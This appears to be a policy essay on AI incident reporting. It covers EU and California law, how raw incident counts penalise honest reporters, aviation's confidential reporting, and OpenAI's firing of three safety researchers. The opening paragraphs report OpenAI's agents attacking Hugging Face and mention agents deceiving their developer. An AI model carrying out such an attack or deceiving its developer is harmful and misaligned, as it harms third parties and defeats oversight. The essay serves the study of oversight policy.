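Article 73 might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, even if every rule had applied, because the article concerns high-risk systems on the European market. California's law may not cover the attack either. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would qualify only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

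The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover the attack more clearly, since the code of practice lists cyberattacks among serious breaches. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required OpenAI to report it but may not require reports of future incidents. A developer deserves more credit for reporting an incident when the law is unclear than when the law clearly requires it.

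But one disclosure reveals little about the total number of incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there have been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies have changed since. Several organisations and researchers have also urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. If nobody checks what developers report, a reporting duty does little to raise the chance of discovery above the one in three from the earlier calculation.

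The European Commission listed public trust among the aims when it drafted guidance on Article 73 (*AI Act*, 2025). Users can't learn which system to avoid from a report that stays in a regulator's files. Such a report might still build trust, as good policies did in White and Eiser's studies, provided people believe the regulator acts on it. But the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules. NHTSA goes further and publishes data from individual crash reports about driverless cars, so outsiders can check a company's safety claims.

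### Why raw counts punish honest reporters

Publishing reports creates a new problem, because the company that looks hardest for failures will have the most to report. Suppose two developers' systems are each used ten million times, and that severe failures always come to light but minor ones do so only if the developer looks for them. The developer that looks harder will then report more minor failures, even if both systems fail equally often.

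| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures, all reported | 2 | 5 |
| Minor failures that happened | 38 | 95 |
| Minor failures reported | 34 | 15 |
| Total reported | 36 | 20 |

Suppose Developer A's system fails 40 times and Developer B's fails 100 times, but A reports nearly twice as many failures as B. If customers choose by the published total, A loses business for its honesty and has a reason to look less hard for failures next year.

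Something similar happens in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. Across eight hospital units, the better-led teams had higher recorded error rates. Her explanation was that nurses on those teams felt safer reporting errors, so more errors came to light.

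The simplest remedy is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. This is necessary when companies differ in size, because a developer with ten times as many users should expect about ten times as many incidents. But it doesn't help compare A and B, whose systems handle the same number of uses. The unit of use also has to be sensible. Measuring incidents per mile driven hid Waymo's problem with construction zones, and measuring them per conversation would hide the fact that an AI agent fails mainly on long tasks.

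Sorting incidents by severity helps more here, because severe failures are harder to miss or conceal. A has two severe failures and B has five, which ranks them correctly, although with so few incidents the difference could easily be due to chance. A also reports 17 minor failures for every severe one, while B reports only three. If the two systems fail in similar ways, B is probably overlooking or hiding most of its minor failures. A regulator could use this ratio to decide which companies to inspect. But companies would then be tempted to classify severe failures as minor, so someone else should check the classification.

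Comparisons also require everyone to count incidents the same way. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on May 18, which one company might report as seven incidents and another as a single software fault. A common format settles such questions in advance. The OECD proposed one with 29 criteria in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). The EU, California and New York still define incidents differently, so their combined total would mean very little.

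### Confidential reports, as in aviation

Aviation handles near misses differently, by keeping the reporter's name secret. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

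The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally imposes no penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

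Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the number of reports to work out how often something happens or to rank airlines. That protects honest reporters from the problem Developer A had, but it also means passengers can't use the system to find out which airline is safer. The system helps find hazards, and it builds trust only indirectly, by making flying safer.

Copying aviation's reporting system for AI would be difficult. There are hundreds of airlines but only a handful of companies with the most capable models, so a report about an unusual failure could identify the developer even without naming it. Details of a security flaw could also help attackers. Still, aviation's division between accidents and near misses would suit AI well. Users need public reports of severe failures to decide what to rely on. Reports of near misses mainly need to reach other developers in time, and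 companies will share more if the reports can't be used against them.

### Staff who talk to outsiders

All these systems depend on someone inside the company being willing to report. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute about what they had shared and how. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides.

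OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details of what the researchers had done. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company describing the investigation as thorough.

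The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

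Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Without that information, the dismissals are weak evidence for or against OpenAI's honesty.

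The dismissals' effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged a culture of open disagreement about safety. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden failure and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it is 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. Silence from inside the company then becomes much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, even if the company has nothing to hide.

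A company needs to keep some things secret, including security flaws and its users' data. It can write down what staff may tell an outside evaluator, and show the evaluator those rules, so that staff don't have to guess. Written rules would also help the embedded assessors, including METR, that OpenAI announced the month after the dismissals, because they will learn little from employees who are afraid to talk to them.

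The law gives limited protection to staff who report problems. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even if the developer has invited it in.
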